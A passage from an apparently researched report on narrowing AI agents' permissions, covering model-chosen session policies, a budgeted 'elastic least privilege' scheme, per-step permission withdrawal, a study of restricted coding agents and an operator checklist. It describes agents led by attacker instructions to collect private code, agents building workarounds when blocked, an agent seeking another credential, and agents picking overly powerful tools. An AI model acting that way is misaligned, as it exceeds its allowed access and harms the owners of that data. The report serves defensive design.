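However, 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% figure also includes these mistaken removals as successes. A general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. Noyan had decided in advance that a system would be ready for use only if its precision was at least 0.90 and it withheld needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks. No version met both conditions.

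The third part of Noyan's design forbids dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests. It removed nothing further when the model was working. Without the model, it removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the points in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both actions in the forbidden combination. Noyan suggests blocking the second action only when an agent attempts it, but did not test this.

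The study measured predictions about harmless tasks, not the behaviour of running agents. An attacker who can influence the task description could also get the model to grant too much access. For now, it would be safest to have the model choose among session policies written by a person, with the role's own policy as an upper limit.

#### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with few permissions and borrow more as needed. Each loan uses units from a budget that refills over time, and the agent can see how many before it chooses an action. They cite a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

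Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is:

*cost* = *W* / (1 − *φ*)

*W* is the combined power of the borrowed permissions, with reading weighted 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The company also forbids certain combinations within one session, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and an outside channel. *φ* is the share of such a combination that the session already includes. When *φ* reaches 1, the system refuses the request regardless of the budget.

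In the paper's example, a coding agent has read public issues, which are untrusted text, so *φ* is 1/3. The rate for borrowing permission to read the code is 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 units per minute. Permission to write to the public repository adds an outside channel, which raises *φ* to 2/3. The rate for reading and writing together is then 4 / (1 − 2/3) = 12 units per minute.

An agent that held both read and write access for 20 minutes would use 240 units. An agent that read first, then held write access for only six minutes, would use 93, including a small surcharge.

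In a second example, an attacker's instructions lead the agent to collect private code. The system blocks the agent from publishing the code, but the agent has access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget runs out. As Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge, a leak can happen in seconds, so the budget limits how long an agent has access but not how much harm it does.

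These numbers come from an illustrative simulation. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would respond to the prices.

Some experimental evidence supports withdrawing permissions after each step. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, compared two systems that gave coding agents the same permissions at the same moments. One withdrew each permission once the agent had finished the step that needed it. That system blocked all ten later attempts to reuse a permission, while the other allowed all ten. The agents completed the same number of tasks under both systems.

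### The cost of narrowing too far

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, published in August 2026, reports that very narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one practitioner's online post about a year of using agents inside a company. Even so, the monograph sensibly advises giving an agent enough read access to understand the problem and restricting write access separately.

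In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how restrictions affected 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three levels of restriction. The strictest level blocked most websites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. It lowered each agent's success rate by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised its average cost by 16% to 167%.

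Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest level. The results for the other 82 depended on whether the benchmark's own solution still worked:

| Tasks | Success without restrictions | Success under the strictest level |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 tasks that needed a different solution | 70.3% | 54.5% |

The two-point difference in the first row is small enough to be chance. Restrictions therefore did little harm when they left the usual way of doing the job open. An operator can easily check whether new limits leave it open by running a known solution under them before giving the job to an agent.

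Agents rarely gave up when a restriction blocked them. In two tasks that were examined more closely, nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling tools from source code. The workarounds were harmless in the test, but an agent that lacks a cloud permission might look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did.

The study didn't restrict cloud permissions, so its figures may not apply to a role like ReportAgent. The agents also weren't warned about the restrictions. Telling an agent what it can't do and how to request more access might reduce the wasted effort.

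### Checklist

An operator who has narrowed a credential should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

1. Does a written description of the job list the requests it needs?
2. Does the inventory include every credential the agent's process can obtain, including those from the metadata address?
3. Does the computed reach combine all the applicable policies, follow routes through other identities, and count unknown answers as allowed?
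4. Has someone tried the job with the new credential, and confirmed that forbidden requests fail?
5. Can the company accept or undo the worst action that remains possible?
6. Are the backups beyond the reach of every identity the agent can use?
7. Does a change to any relevant policy trigger a new analysis before the agent runs again?
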